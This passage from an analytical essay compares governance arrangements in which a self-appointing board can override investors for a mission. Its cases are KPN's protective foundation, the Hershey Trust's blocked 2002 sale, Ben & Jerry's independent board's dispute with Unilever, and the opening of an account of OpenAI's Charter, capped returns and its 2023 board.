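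Three years later, a ruling on another company, ASMI, made such challenges harder. The Supreme Court decided that the Enterprise Chamber, in an inquiry into the company's management, could not review the foundation's use of its option. Chazen and Werdmuller note that legal commentators criticised this part of the ruling, and that it may have depended on how the parties argued the case. Shareholders also can't easily remove a defence by voting. Mondaq's *Dutch court denies shareholder vote on Fugro poison pill* reports that when Boskalis, a shareholder in Fugro, wanted a vote on a recommendation to end one of Fugro's defences, a court treated this as a matter of strategy for the board to decide.

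According to Loyens & Loeff's *Introducing the Dutch protective foundation*, the company and the foundation must undo the intervention once the threat subsides, usually by cancelling the shares. Buren stresses that there is no maximum period for the intervention. Both can be true, which leaves a foundation a good deal of room if a bidder refuses to go away. KPN's foundation, Foundation Preference Shares B KPN, has a stricter policy. In its *Policy of the Foundation*, it says that, barring exceptional circumstances, it should use its votes for only a limited period, because KPN's management should not ignore a change in the balance of power among shareholders for long.

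América Móvil never took the foundation to court, so no judge decided whether the intervention in KPN was proportionate. Steins Bisschop suggests that América Móvil may have feared losing, or may not have wanted to enter the European market through a hostile takeover. Chazen and Werdmuller wrote in 2015 that it was untested how far a foundation could go to block a bid that most ordinary shareholders support and the company's board opposes.

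### The lost premium

A bidder for a whole company usually offers a premium over the market price, because it is buying control as well as a share of the profits. When América Móvil withdrew its offer, it said the foundation had acted "to the detriment of KPN shareholders" who wanted to accept.

Steins Bisschop objects more broadly that votes should be in proportion to the capital people provide, yet a foundation gets a vote for a fraction of what a bidder would pay. At KPN, the foundation paid six cents a share, against the bidder's €2.40. Ordinary shareholders lose control of the company without being paid a premium. Steins Bisschop also regards the financing as artificial, because the foundation has almost nothing to offer the bank as security. Had KPN gone bankrupt while the shares were outstanding, its creditors could have demanded the unpaid three quarters of the nominal value, about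 €766 million, from a foundation that had no means of paying.

The case for the foundation is that it gained time to bargain on behalf of employees and customers as well as shareholders. Employees and customers have no shares to sell, so they have no say in whether a bid succeeds. Shareholders can also gain from a delay, because a bidder that cannot bypass the board may have to raise its price. Some commentators thought the foundation had acted to help KPN's board get a higher price and firmer assurances.

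The talks produced neither a better offer for shareholders nor written commitments to employees and customers, though KPN did stay independent. It is hard to say how much the shareholders lost. KPN's shares closed at €2.43 on the day América Móvil withdrew, slightly above its offer, but that price may still have reflected hopes of a higher bid.

KPN had also had this defence since its listing, so the price shareholders paid presumably took some account of it. This answers only part of the objection, because in 2006 shareholders refused to renew the board's authority to issue preference shares, and the foundation's option remained in force anyway. A company's shareholders typically cannot revoke such an option by themselves.

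### Why the foundation could use its power

The foundation's board knew when to act because América Móvil had publicly announced its plans, with a price and a date. Board members could disagree about whether the bid was bad for KPN, but it clearly put KPN's independence at stake. Novo Nordisk's foundation had a harder judgement to make because its company had lost ground gradually. The directors who hold OpenAI's stop power, the legal authority to delay or halt an AI model, may have no comparable event to act on.

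The defence also took only one step. Five people decided to exercise an option, a bank lent the money, and the balance of votes changed that day. Nobody at KPN had to change a product, give up a customer or carry out an order they disagreed with. The step was easy to reverse, and shareholders reversed it within months. A foundation that wanted to change how a company runs its business would need managers' cooperation for years.

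KPN's directors had little reason to resist, because the foundation was protecting their company from an outsider. Chazen and Werdmuller point out that a company can rely on this defence only if the foundation's board shares the concerns of the company's board. KPN even covered the cost by repaying the foundation and adding something close to a dividend.

The foundation listed Dutch society among the interests it was protecting, and the public had a real interest in who controlled the telephone network. But the state did not rely on the foundation to protect that interest. In March 2019 a bill to prevent undesirable control of telecoms companies went to the Dutch parliament. Financier Worldwide's *Dauntless Dutch defending* calls the bill a direct, if delayed, consequence of América Móvil's attempt. The foundation's option was useful against a buyer who might have run the network badly. It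 would not have helped if KPN itself had cut maintenance to save money and left people unable to call an ambulance, because there would have been no bidder to outvote.

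## The Hershey Trust: a company held for the benefit of a school

KPN's foundation existed to keep unwelcome buyers away, but in July 2002 the trustees who control Hershey, the American chocolate maker, looked for a buyer. They thought the school they run for poor children was taking too much risk by depending on one company. Pennsylvania's attorney general took them to court, mainly to protect local jobs, which the trust's deed does not mention.

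### A deed about a school

Milton Hershey and his wife Catherine, who had no children, signed the deed founding a boarding school for orphan boys in 1909. Their original gift was 486 acres of farmland. Milton added shares in the chocolate company in November 1918, according to Milton Hershey School's *Milton Hershey’s History with The New York Times*. The school now takes poor girls as well as boys. Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, put the number of pupils at about 1,700.

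Under Milton Hershey School's *Second Restated Deed of Trust* (1976), the Hershey Trust Company holds the assets as trustee, and a board of managers runs the school. The trust company chooses the managers from its own directors, and in practice the same people sit on both boards. Milton Hershey left the shares in the trust company to the trust, so no outside owner elects the company's directors, and they in effect appoint themselves.

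All the money must go to the school. The managers may spend only the income on running it, and they must admit as many children as they think the income will support. If there are too many applicants, children born in the three nearest counties come first.

The deed does not require the trustees to keep the chocolate company. It lets them invest in any securities they "may consider safe" and shields them from liability for choices made in good faith. Kurie's *From Chocolate to ChatGPT* notes that successive trustees have chosen to keep control of Hershey. The trust now has about 80% of the votes and 28% of the equity, and its total assets are worth around $23 billion.

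### The plan to sell

In 2002 the trust had 77% of Hershey's votes and 32% of its shares, and those shares made up more than half of the trust's assets. A portfolio this concentrated carries extra risk without extra expected return. Klick and Sitkoff illustrate the point with ten companies that have the same expected return and risk. If the companies' results are independent, an investor who holds all ten has the same expected return as an investor who holds one, with a tenth of the variance.

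The collapse of Enron had made the trustees more aware of this danger. According to press reports, the attorney general's own office had urged them in December 2001 to diversify. They rejected a buyback, in which Hershey would have bought some of the trust's shares, and asked the company to seek bids for the whole business. In a press release quoted by Education Week (2002), the trust company explained that it had "fiduciary responsibilities to diversify and protect the assets of the trust".

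News of the planned sale broke on 25 July. Hershey's chief executive said publicly that he disagreed with it. Residents of the town of Hershey, which Milton Hershey had built around his factory, feared that a buyer would close it, and they held a rally under the slogan "Derail the Sale". The school's alumni association and six former trustees objected too. The attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was the Republican candidate for governor that November, and his Democratic opponent both publicly opposed the sale.

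### The attorney general's case

Fisher's office represents the public in cases about charitable trusts. In August he asked a local court to make any sale subject to its approval, and to bar the trustees from agreeing to one in the meantime.

At the hearing on 3 September, Richard Zimmerman, a former chief executive of Hershey, testified that a buyer would cut duplicate jobs and close less efficient plants, probably starting with the old one in Hershey. The trustees' investment adviser testified that their portfolio was twice as risky as that of a typical university or independent school, but admitted that he had never known the school to lack the money it needed. Fisher's lawyers conceded that diversification was desirable and argued only that it was not urgent.

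Judge Warren Morgan granted the injunction the next day. His reasons appear in the Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania's *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust* (2002). He thought a sale would probably harm Hershey's employees and the surrounding township, and that the sale looked "excessive and unnecessary for any foreseeable needs of the Trust", which in 1999 had about $750 million in unspent income. He also asked why the trustees could not sell some shares and still keep control.

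Morgan also doubted that the trustees had a duty to diversify. Pennsylvania had not traditionally required diversification, and a 1999 law that introduced the duty exempted existing trusts. Klick and Sitkoff reply that a trustee's general duty of prudence usually requires diversification anyway. The trustees clearly had the power to sell, but it is much less clear that they had a duty to.

The trustees met on 17 September to consider the bids. Wrigley, the chewing-gum company, offered $12.5 billion in cash and shares, or about $89 for each Hershey share, which had traded at $62.50 before news of the possible sale. It also promised to keep the local factories open. Nestlé and Cadbury jointly offered $10.5 billion. By then the trustees' chairman had received death threats and had an armed guard at his home. After ten hours, the trustees voted ten to seven to reject every bid.

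The appeal court upheld the injunction the following day by four votes to one. The majority considered only whether Morgan had reasonable grounds, not whether an attorney general may block an otherwise lawful sale to protect the public. Judge Pellegrini dissented, arguing that an attorney general may not. In his view, the attorney general's powers over a charity had to serve its founder's wishes, and no law made him a co-trustee. No court later settled the question, because the trustees had dropped the sale.

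### What trustees must now prove

In October Morgan dissolved the injunction but ordered the trust to give the attorney general prompt written notice of any future plan to sell its controlling stake, as PLANSPONSOR reported. He also criticised the trustees, only four of whom lived near Hershey, as too distant from the charity. In November Fisher announced that ten of the 17 trustees would leave, including all seven who had voted to continue with the sale. The four new members all came from central Pennsylvania.

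The state legislature also changed the law. An early version of the proposal, described in Herald-Standard's *Judge issues temporary restraining order against Hershey sale*, would have allowed trustees to consider a community's interests before selling a controlling stake. The act the governor signed on 6 November 2002 requires trustees of a charitable trust to consider an asset's special relationship with the community and its economic importance there when they make investment decisions.

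Stricter rules apply if the founder gave the trust control of a listed company. Before selling control, the trustees must notify the attorney general and the company's employees in Pennsylvania. If the attorney general challenges the sale, the trustees must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that the sale is necessary either to keep the company viable and prevent a significant loss of trust assets, or to avoid harm to the charity's purpose.

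The trustees could hardly have met this test in 2002, when Hershey was profitable and the school had more money than it needed. The legislature in effect gave the company much of the protection that Milton Hershey left out of his deed and that the Novo Nordisk Foundation's founders wrote into their articles.

The law still allows some diversification. The trust has reduced its share of the equity from 32% to about 28% since 2002 without losing control. In March 2026, the trust adopted a 10b5-1 plan, which sets the terms of share trades in advance, according to Hershey Trust Company's *News & Updates*.

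### What the cancelled sale cost

Klick and Sitkoff tried to measure what the trust and other shareholders lost. They used an event study, which compares a share's movement on the day of some news with the movement one would expect from the market as a whole. Using the 100 trading days before the announcement, they estimated how Hershey's shares usually moved with the S&P 500, an index of large American companies:

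expected return = a + b × return on the S&P 500

Here a and b are constants that best fit Hershey's past returns. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one.

| Date in 2002 | News | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July | Trustees plan to sell | +25.3% | +25.5% |
| 4 September | Court blocks the sale | −4.1% | −4.7% |
| 18 September | Trustees have dropped the sale | −11.9% | −11.8% |

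The first and last results are far too large to be chance. The rise on 25 July was 21 times the standard deviation of Hershey's abnormal returns in the earlier period. Three other food companies also had unusually good days on 25 July, but allowing for this lowers the estimate only to 22.6%. The evidence on the injunction is weaker. When Klick and Sitkoff compared the injunction result with 600 randomly chosen days, they found roughly a 9% chance of a move that unusual.

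Klick and Sitkoff put the loss to all shareholders at $2.7 billion and the trust's part at $850 million. They multiplied 25.5% by Hershey's market value after the jump, which makes both figures somewhat too high. The value before the jump, about $8.5 billion, gives a total loss of roughly $2.2 billion, including $700 million for the trust.

Klick and Sitkoff blame much of this gap on the trustees, arguing that with three quarters of the votes they should already have made the managers run Hershey more profitably. But the price may also have risen because investors expected the usual takeover premium, and the study cannot separate the two explanations. Klick and Sitkoff answer that the trust missed out on the money either way.

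They are wary of using Wrigley's bid to measure the loss, since Wrigley's managers may have offered too much because they wanted to run a larger company. That is a good reason to leave the bid out when estimating the loss to society, but the school would have gained from a buyer who overpaid. The bid was $26.50 a share above the old price, so the trust turned down a gain of about $1.2 billion, although part of the payment would have been in Wrigley's own shares.

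The trust's later returns do not show whether it was right to keep the company, because a risk can turn out well without having been sensible. In October 2007 the trust's chair complained that Hershey's share price had grown only half as fast as the S&P 500 since January 2002. Yet Fortune (2016) reported that the trust's Hershey shares had returned 384%, including dividends, compared with 133% for the index.

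### The children and the town

Klick and Sitkoff argue that Fisher sacrificed the children's interests to his own campaign and to local jobs. Traditional trust law does not let trustees give up their beneficiaries' money to help someone else, however deserving. Even if the trust had been allowed to help the town, keeping the company was an expensive way to do it. The trustees could have sold their shares, given the town the whole gain and still had a safer portfolio. Klick and Sitkoff estimate that the trust lost $67,000 for each resident of Hershey.

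Even though the trust kept the company, Hershey announced in 2007 that it would cut 1,500 jobs, 12% of its workforce, and open a factory in Mexico.

The weak point in this argument is that the school had more money than it was using. In early 2005 it had no more pupils than in 1963. Klick and Sitkoff themselves accept that another $850 million would not have affected the school's daily operation, so the pupils already there lost little, if anything, when the sale fell through.

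But the deed requires the managers to admit as many children as the income can support, so the losers may have been children a larger school could have taken. In 1999, Morgan refused to let the trust spend its surplus on a research institute, holding that the Hersheys' main intention was to care for as many children as the income would permit. Three years later, he treated the surplus as a reason the trust did not need to sell.

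The town's defenders base their case on what Milton Hershey built. Morgan described a "symbiotic relationship" between the school, the community and the company, and noted that Milton Hershey had put the school in the town and favoured local children. Kurie adds that residents and employees came to rely on the arrangement over several generations. August Memmi, a township supervisor, told Florida Trend that residents' parents and grandparents had worked for Milton Hershey, and that the community would lose part of itself if the company went away.

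These are good reasons to take the town's losses seriously, but they do not show that the trust had a duty to keep the company for the town's sake. Milton Hershey set up a separate foundation in 1935 to educate township residents and later another trust to support the township's public schools, so he evidently could provide for the town when he wanted to. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust* reports that he considered selling the company more than once. The town had a stronger claim against the state, which could have paid for retraining or new industry without making a children's charity bear the cost.

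The trust's purpose of supporting the school had helped to preserve Hershey for decades, but the trustees thought that their duty to the school required them to sell the company. A board with a duty to keep the company going would not have faced this conflict. The children could not easily object when the state intervened. The attorney general was responsible for enforcing the trust on their behalf, and he told the court that the trust's ultimate beneficiary was the public at large. Klick and Sitkoff note that Pennsylvania's Supreme Court confirmed in 2006 that the school's alumni association could not sue the trustees.

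Fisher thus brought in people whom the deed had never named as beneficiaries, without changing its text. His successors have continued to press the trust. Fortune (2016) reported that the attorney general's office threatened in 2016 to remove trustees unless the trust reformed its governance. The trust had just rejected a $23 billion offer for Hershey from Mondelez.

Kurie sees a similar role for California's attorney general in supervising the OpenAI Foundation, which holds about 26% of OpenAI. But the attorney general in the Hershey case had an unusually easy task, because the employees and the company's chief executive also wanted the business to carry on as before. An official who tried to protect the public from a company's own product would probably face opposition from its employees and chief executive.

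## Ben & Jerry's: a board that put a social mission before its owner

Hershey's employees and chief executive wanted the same outcome as the official who stopped the sale. The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, an American ice cream maker, had no such help in 2021 when they tried to end sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever, the consumer goods group that owned the company, had chosen its chief executive and opposed the decision. Within a year Unilever had ensured that the sales would continue, and by late January 2026 all the independent directors had gone. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) treat the case as a warning to investors in OpenAI and Anthropic.

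### The 2000 agreement

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978, and the company became known for its progressive politics. By 1999 its share price had fallen almost 50% from its peak. Unilever bought it in 2000 for $43.60 a share, or $326 million in total according to Just Food. To win the company over, Unilever agreed to share power with an independent board.

| Matter | Who decided |
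|---|---|
| Social mission | The board, which had "primary responsibility" |
| Integrity of the brand | The board, which could block new products, marketing and trademark licences |
| Charitable gifts | The board |
| Choice of chief executive | Unilever, after consulting the board |
| Finance and operations | Unilever, through the chief executive |
| Anything else | Unilever |

Nine of the 11 seats belonged to independent directors, who elected their own successors. Unilever filled the other two, one with the chief executive. It could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked it to. Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), the directors' court brief, quotes a former Unilever chief counsel as saying that the company could not "run out the clock" on the board. Food Online (2000) reported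 that two board members could sue Unilever at Unilever's expense if it broke the agreement.

Under Vermont law, the directors had a fiduciary duty to act in what they reasonably believed to be the corporation's best interests, which left them a lot of freedom. The company's articles described its social mission as "progressive" and "nonpartisan". The mission could evolve, as long as it stayed consistent with the company's history.

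The board and Unilever kept their disputes private for about twenty years. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing the factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The directors say Unilever dropped the plan after they objected that it would devastate the local economy.

### The decision on the West Bank

Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's under licence since the late 1980s, in Israel and in the territory it controls beyond its 1967 borders. Around 2014, activists began pressing the board to stop sales in that territory. In July 2020 the board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements there. On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

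The announcement also promised that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The chief executive had added this promise against the board's wishes, and the board publicly accused Unilever of violating the agreement. Fried and Reiter point out that Israeli law forbids companies to refuse customers because of where they live, so Ben & Jerry's may not have been able to stop selling in the settlements while staying in Israel.

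More than 30 American states had laws against investing in or doing business with companies that boycott Israel. At least six told their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's fund held $111 million in Unilever shares, and *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) puts the total for all the states at almost $1 billion. The activist investor Nelson Peltz, whose fund had been buying Unilever shares, advised the company's chief executive, Alan Jope, to end the boycott. Peltz joined Unilever's board in July 2022, and Jope announced his retirement that September.

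Zinger also sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him the rights he needed to run the business in Israel and the territories, including the Hebrew trademarks. He had been a licensee whose contract could lapse, but the settlement let him sell the ice cream there for as long as he liked.

### The fall in Unilever's share price

Fried and Reiter report that Unilever's shares lost almost $10 billion in value within a very short period, when the company was worth about $150 billion. Gioino reports that the shares fell 8% in the first week and more than a fifth over six months.

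Much of this probably had other causes. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that Unilever published disappointing results at around the same time. They cite a 22 July news report for the fall, and its headline attributes it to rising commodity prices. Over six months, even more other factors could have contributed. A Reuters headline they cite on Jope's departure mentions Peltz and a "GSK debacle", Unilever's failed attempt to buy a consumer health business, but not Ben & Jerry's.

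Fried and Reiter stress that the loss was far larger than the value of Ben & Jerry's itself, but the size of the loss is also a reason to doubt that the decision caused it. To cause a loss that large, the decision would have had to damage Unilever's other brands, such as Dove and Hellmann's. The states' share sales can't explain much of the loss either. The states sold less than 1% of the company, and when a pension fund sells shares, another investor buys them and no money leaves the business.

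An event study of the few days between the announcement and the results, like Klick and Sitkoff's study of Hershey, could give a better answer, but Fried and Reiter do not offer one. The decision clearly brought Unilever lawsuits and political trouble and distracted its management. It may well have lowered the share price somewhat, but the evidence does not support a figure of $10 billion.

### The settlement and the end of the board

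In July 2022 the independent directors sued Unilever over the transfer to Zinger. The two sides settled in December. Zinger kept the business, but Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and agreed to pay $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups that Mittal would choose with Unilever's consent. In an August 2023 amendment, Unilever also agreed to pay $2 million a year for at least ten years to a company that buys almonds from Palestinian farmers, or directly for the farmers' benefit.

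The settlement soon led to new disputes. Unilever rejected the first two groups Mittal chose, both supporters of the boycott movement, and in March 2024 an arbitrator found this reasonable. Unilever then rejected two more. In November 2024 the board sued again, accusing Unilever of withholding money and blocking statements about Gaza. It later added a complaint about planned criticism of President Trump. Unilever denied censoring anyone. In June 2025 it stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity that had received about $5 million a year from the company, saying the trustees were resisting an audit. Greenfield left that September, writing in a letter quoted by Fortune (2025) that the brand had lost its independence.

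Unilever had meanwhile announced, in March 2024, that it would separate its whole ice cream division as part of a wider growth strategy, according to van den Hoek (2025), in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*. Fried and Reiter suspect that Unilever also wanted to get rid of the independent directors. That may have been one reason, but probably not the main one, because the division also included Magnum, Breyers and Wall's. The new owner, The Magnum Ice Cream Company, began trading in December 2025. Unilever kept a 19.9% stake, according to Reuters' *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* (2026).

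Magnum quickly pushed out the board's independent directors, which Unilever had not managed to do in four years. The same month, Ben & Jerry's adopted a nine-year term limit that counted years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two other directors. The company said the change would preserve its historical social mission, according to Jha's *Ben & Jerry's changes board governance rules* (2025). The other independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. By late January, only two of eight board members remained, both linked to Magnum or Unilever, according to Bloomberg's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

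The former directors challenged these changes in court, arguing that the 2000 agreement protected them from removal. On 21 August 2026, federal judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that he found the agreement gave the independent directors no right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. They can still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue $4.5 million in payments that they say Unilever missed.

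Mittal is also suing Unilever and Magnum for defamation, while Magnum accuses her of fostering a toxic culture, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). In July the Ben & Jerry's Foundation warned that it might be unable to keep operating without its funding. Magnum replied that it was "firmly committed" to providing the money (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*).

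### Fried and Reiter's case against mission guardians

Fried and Reiter call people "self-appointed mission guardians" if they choose their own successors, cannot be dismissed by investors, and may override investors for the sake of a social mission. They know of only three companies that have combined such guardians with profit-seeking investors and a mission sharply at odds with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Patagonia and Bosch are not among them because they have no profit-seeking outside investors.

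Critics usually expect such a board to do too little, with the mission gradually giving way because the company needs investors' money and its staff own shares. Fried and Reiter accept this danger but think a board may also do too much. Benefiting society is too open-ended a goal for a company to reward directors for achieving, and investors cannot remove directors who pursue it badly. Such directors might therefore spend a great deal of other people's money on a plan that sets back their own cause.

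Fried and Reiter call this outcome "double trouble". At Ben & Jerry's, they argue, the directors harmed Unilever and also secured Zinger's right to sell the ice cream the board wanted to withdraw. They would not count a loss to investors alone as a failure, because a board that gives up profit and advances its mission has done its job. They see a similar result at OpenAI, whose board dismissed its chief executive in 2023 and soon had to take him back. Anthropic has avoided this so far, perhaps because of its supermajority override, which lets investors with a large enough share of the votes end the guardians' powers. Fried and Reiter recommend an override to any company that installs guardians, though they admit that it also makes the guardians less able to protect the public.

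They do not claim that guardians always fail, and they say they do not know whether OpenAI's are good for society. Fried told Gioino that he was not accusing OpenAI's former directors of doing the wrong thing. The paper discloses that Fried has worked as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the Ben & Jerry's disputes.

Their most persuasive point is that nobody in 2000 could have known who would be Ben & Jerry's independent directors in 2021, or what those people would think the mission required. The first independent directors had served on the company's board before the takeover and kept their disputes with Unilever private, but any board that chooses its own successors becomes harder to predict the longer the arrangement lasts.

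### The comparison with Hershey and Novo Nordisk

Self-appointing boards have controlled Hershey and Novo Nordisk for decades without ruining the companies' investors, but Fried and Reiter think this should not reassure anyone who buys shares in OpenAI. Hershey's trustees need money for a school, so they have good reason to appoint directors who pursue profit. The Novo Nordisk Foundation needs dividends for its grants, and in Fried and Reiter's view it fulfills its duty to provide a stable basis for the company simply by keeping control. Both therefore want much the same thing as other shareholders, whereas OpenAI's foundation may have to block a profitable product because it is dangerous.

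This difference is real and matches Eldar and Ørberg's distinction between control for income and control for a social aim. But Fried and Reiter go too far in concluding that a severe conflict with investors is impossible at such companies. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, for example, could have to refuse investors who wanted to close the company's laboratories. Klick and Sitkoff estimate that Hershey's shareholders lost $2.7 billion when the 2002 sale was cancelled, though that figure is probably somewhat too high. Because the trustees had wanted to sell until the state intervened, the loss partly supports Fried and Reiter's view of their motives. However, the trust rejected another large offer in 2016.

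KPN is a better counterexample. Its foundation had no income to protect and no beneficiaries to pay, yet it stopped a €7.2 billion bid. Fried and Reiter find only three cases partly because they count only social missions. Investors can also lose money to a board that protects a company's independence, and they may have just as little power to remove that board. But the KPN foundation's intervention lasted less than seven months, and a board with a mission like OpenAI's could oppose profitable products year after year.

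### A board with half the power

Two failures are weak evidence about how often such boards fail. Even if each board had only a one in three chance of failing, both would fail one time in nine. Ben & Jerry's also went two decades without an open conflict, which is a long time for a company and its owner to divide power.

The more serious difficulty is that the directors at Ben & Jerry's never had full control. They could object to a licence, but the chief executive and all the staff answered to Unilever. Unilever rewrote their announcement, sold the Israeli business without their consent and refused to pay the charities they chose. Their attempt may have failed because they could challenge Unilever but not overrule it. If they had been able to block the transfer to Zinger, Unilever might have lost more money, but the directors would have had a much better chance of success.

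Fried and Reiter partly anticipate this objection. They note that the legality of the directors' removal is disputed, and that for more than four years everyone, including Unilever, acted as if nobody could remove them. Castel's ruling came three months after their paper and makes the directors' position look even weaker, because a board that cannot sue for the company has trouble enforcing the agreement that created it.

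Other legal scholars, writing before Fried and Reiter, draw nearly the opposite lesson from such cases. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024) blames a parent company that nobody can restrain, and argues that the law should impose duties on parents to protect subsidiaries with a social purpose. Eldar and Ørberg want stronger safeguards against outside investors who undermine a company's mission, whereas a supermajority override would give those investors more power.

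It is also debatable whether the directors achieved the opposite of their aim. If they had done nothing, Zinger would probably have kept selling the ice cream under licence. Their decision made his position permanent, which was a defeat, but it also led to a settlement that promised $25 million for causes they supported.

Fried and Reiter also argue that the board went beyond its mission, which they say had dealt with matters such as sustainability, charity and genetically modified ingredients. The directors reply that the company had campaigned on the Gulf War and Cold War military spending before Unilever bought it. The articles partly support the directors because they refer to eliminating injustice in "international communities", though a position on Israel and the Palestinians is hard to call nonpartisan. If Fried and Reiter are right, a narrower purpose clause might have prevented the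 dispute.

A narrower clause would be harder to write for an AI developer, because nobody can list in advance all the ways its products might hurt people. The cases also differ in purpose. Ben & Jerry's directors objected to where the company sold its ice cream and what those sales implied. They were not trying to prevent the product itself from hurting people, which is the purpose that matters for AI.

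## OpenAI's 2018 Charter and the dismissal of its chief executive

The directors of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, led a nonprofit founded in 2015 whose Charter puts the public ahead of investors. Unlike the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, they could choose and dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed Sam Altman. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

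### A duty to humanity

The Charter defines OpenAI's mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI planned to build such systems itself, but it would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve it. OpenAI could therefore achieve its mission without surviving as a company. The board of the Hempel Foundation must keep a paint maker going, so it could not fulfil its purpose if that company did not survive.

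Under the first of the charter's four principles, broadly distributed benefits, OpenAI commits to using any influence over AGI for the good of all and to avoiding uses that harm humanity or concentrate power too much. It adds that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It expects to need a great deal of money and promises to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders.

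A fiduciary duty to humanity is unusual because humanity cannot instruct, replace or sue directors, and its members want different things. In law, OpenAI's directors owed their duty to the nonprofit and its charitable purpose, much as a foundation's board does. The Charter's wording still puts investors second, but it is much less useful when the public's own interests conflict, for example over a model that could speed up medical research and also help someone make a weapon.

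In the principle on long-term safety, OpenAI commits to research on making AGI safe and makes a promise about rivals. In the principle on cooperation, it discusses working with other institutions and warns that it will probably publish less of its research as safety concerns grow.

Under the remaining principle, on technical leadership, OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI affects society, because arguing for safety would not be enough. A director who wants to release a risky model can therefore argue that OpenAI would lose its influence if it fell behind. The Charter also gives the board a reason to stop, but it does not rank the two.

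### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing and start assisting that project. The two sides would agree on the details case by case. OpenAI gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of what might trigger the promise.

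The Charter does not appoint anyone to judge whether these conditions are met, so the decision would fall to OpenAI and ultimately to the nonprofit's board. To decide whether a rival was safety-conscious, the directors would have to rely on the rival's account of its own precautions or get access to its confidential research. They would also have to forecast the rival's progress with the help of OpenAI's researchers and executives, who would lose the most if OpenAI stopped.

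The example has a gap even if everyone forecasts honestly. Suppose three careful rivals each have a 40% chance of building AGI within two years, and their chances are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%, yet no single rival meets the trigger. In a close race, OpenAI could also believe that it was ahead, and then the promise would not apply.

Nobody could easily enforce the promise. A rival could not sue for breach of contract until it had signed one with OpenAI, and members of the public generally cannot sue a charity for neglecting its purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise the nonprofit, were best placed to enforce it. Not For Private Gain (2025), a letter to them from a former OpenAI employee, a legal scholar and three members of advocacy groups, argued that they could hold OpenAI to its Charter. It quoted the company's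 operating agreement, under which the mission and the Charter's principles "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit".

That is a stronger basis than most corporate promises have. But Pennsylvania's attorney general could act at Hershey because the trustees were about to sell a particular company. An attorney general who wanted to enforce OpenAI's promise would have to show that its board was wrong about a rival's progress, and the clause gives only an example of what would trigger it. The promise is more useful as a permission, because directors who decided to stop could point to it when investors complained. OpenAI kept the promise, along with the rest of the Charter, in its 2025 restructuring, according to Not For Private Gain.

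### Capped returns

OpenAI soon needed far more money than donors were giving. Its founders had announced $1 billion in pledges, but only about $130 million arrived, by OpenAI's account in *Non-profit motives*. In March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit company controlled by the nonprofit's board, saying it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing power and staff.

Investors and employees could own a stake in the new company, but their returns were capped. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, or $1 billion on a $10 million investment. Anything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor, and Altman said in 2021 that they were in single digits, according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. A later rule change would have raised the cap by 20% a year from 2025, doubling it in about four years.

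The cap determined who would benefit from an enormous success, but it did much less to reduce the pressure for faster growth before then. An investor whose returns are capped at 100 times their investment, and whose stake has grown fivefold, has almost as much reason to want faster growth as an investor with no cap.

OpenAI dealt with that pressure through its contracts and voting rules. All investors and employees signed an agreement that the company's duty to the Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. OpenAI printed this warning in a large purple box at the start of the paperwork. According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, OpenAI advised investors in a later version to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions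 where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

The board would also decide when OpenAI had achieved AGI. At that point Microsoft, the largest investor, would lose its rights to newer technology. Microsoft had no seat on the board and no vote. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, put Microsoft's total investment at $13.75 billion, beginning with $1 billion in 2019. Microsoft provided much of this as computing services.

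### Five days in November 2023

By November 2023, several departures had reduced the board to six people. They were Altman; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chair; Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist; and three independent directors. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University.

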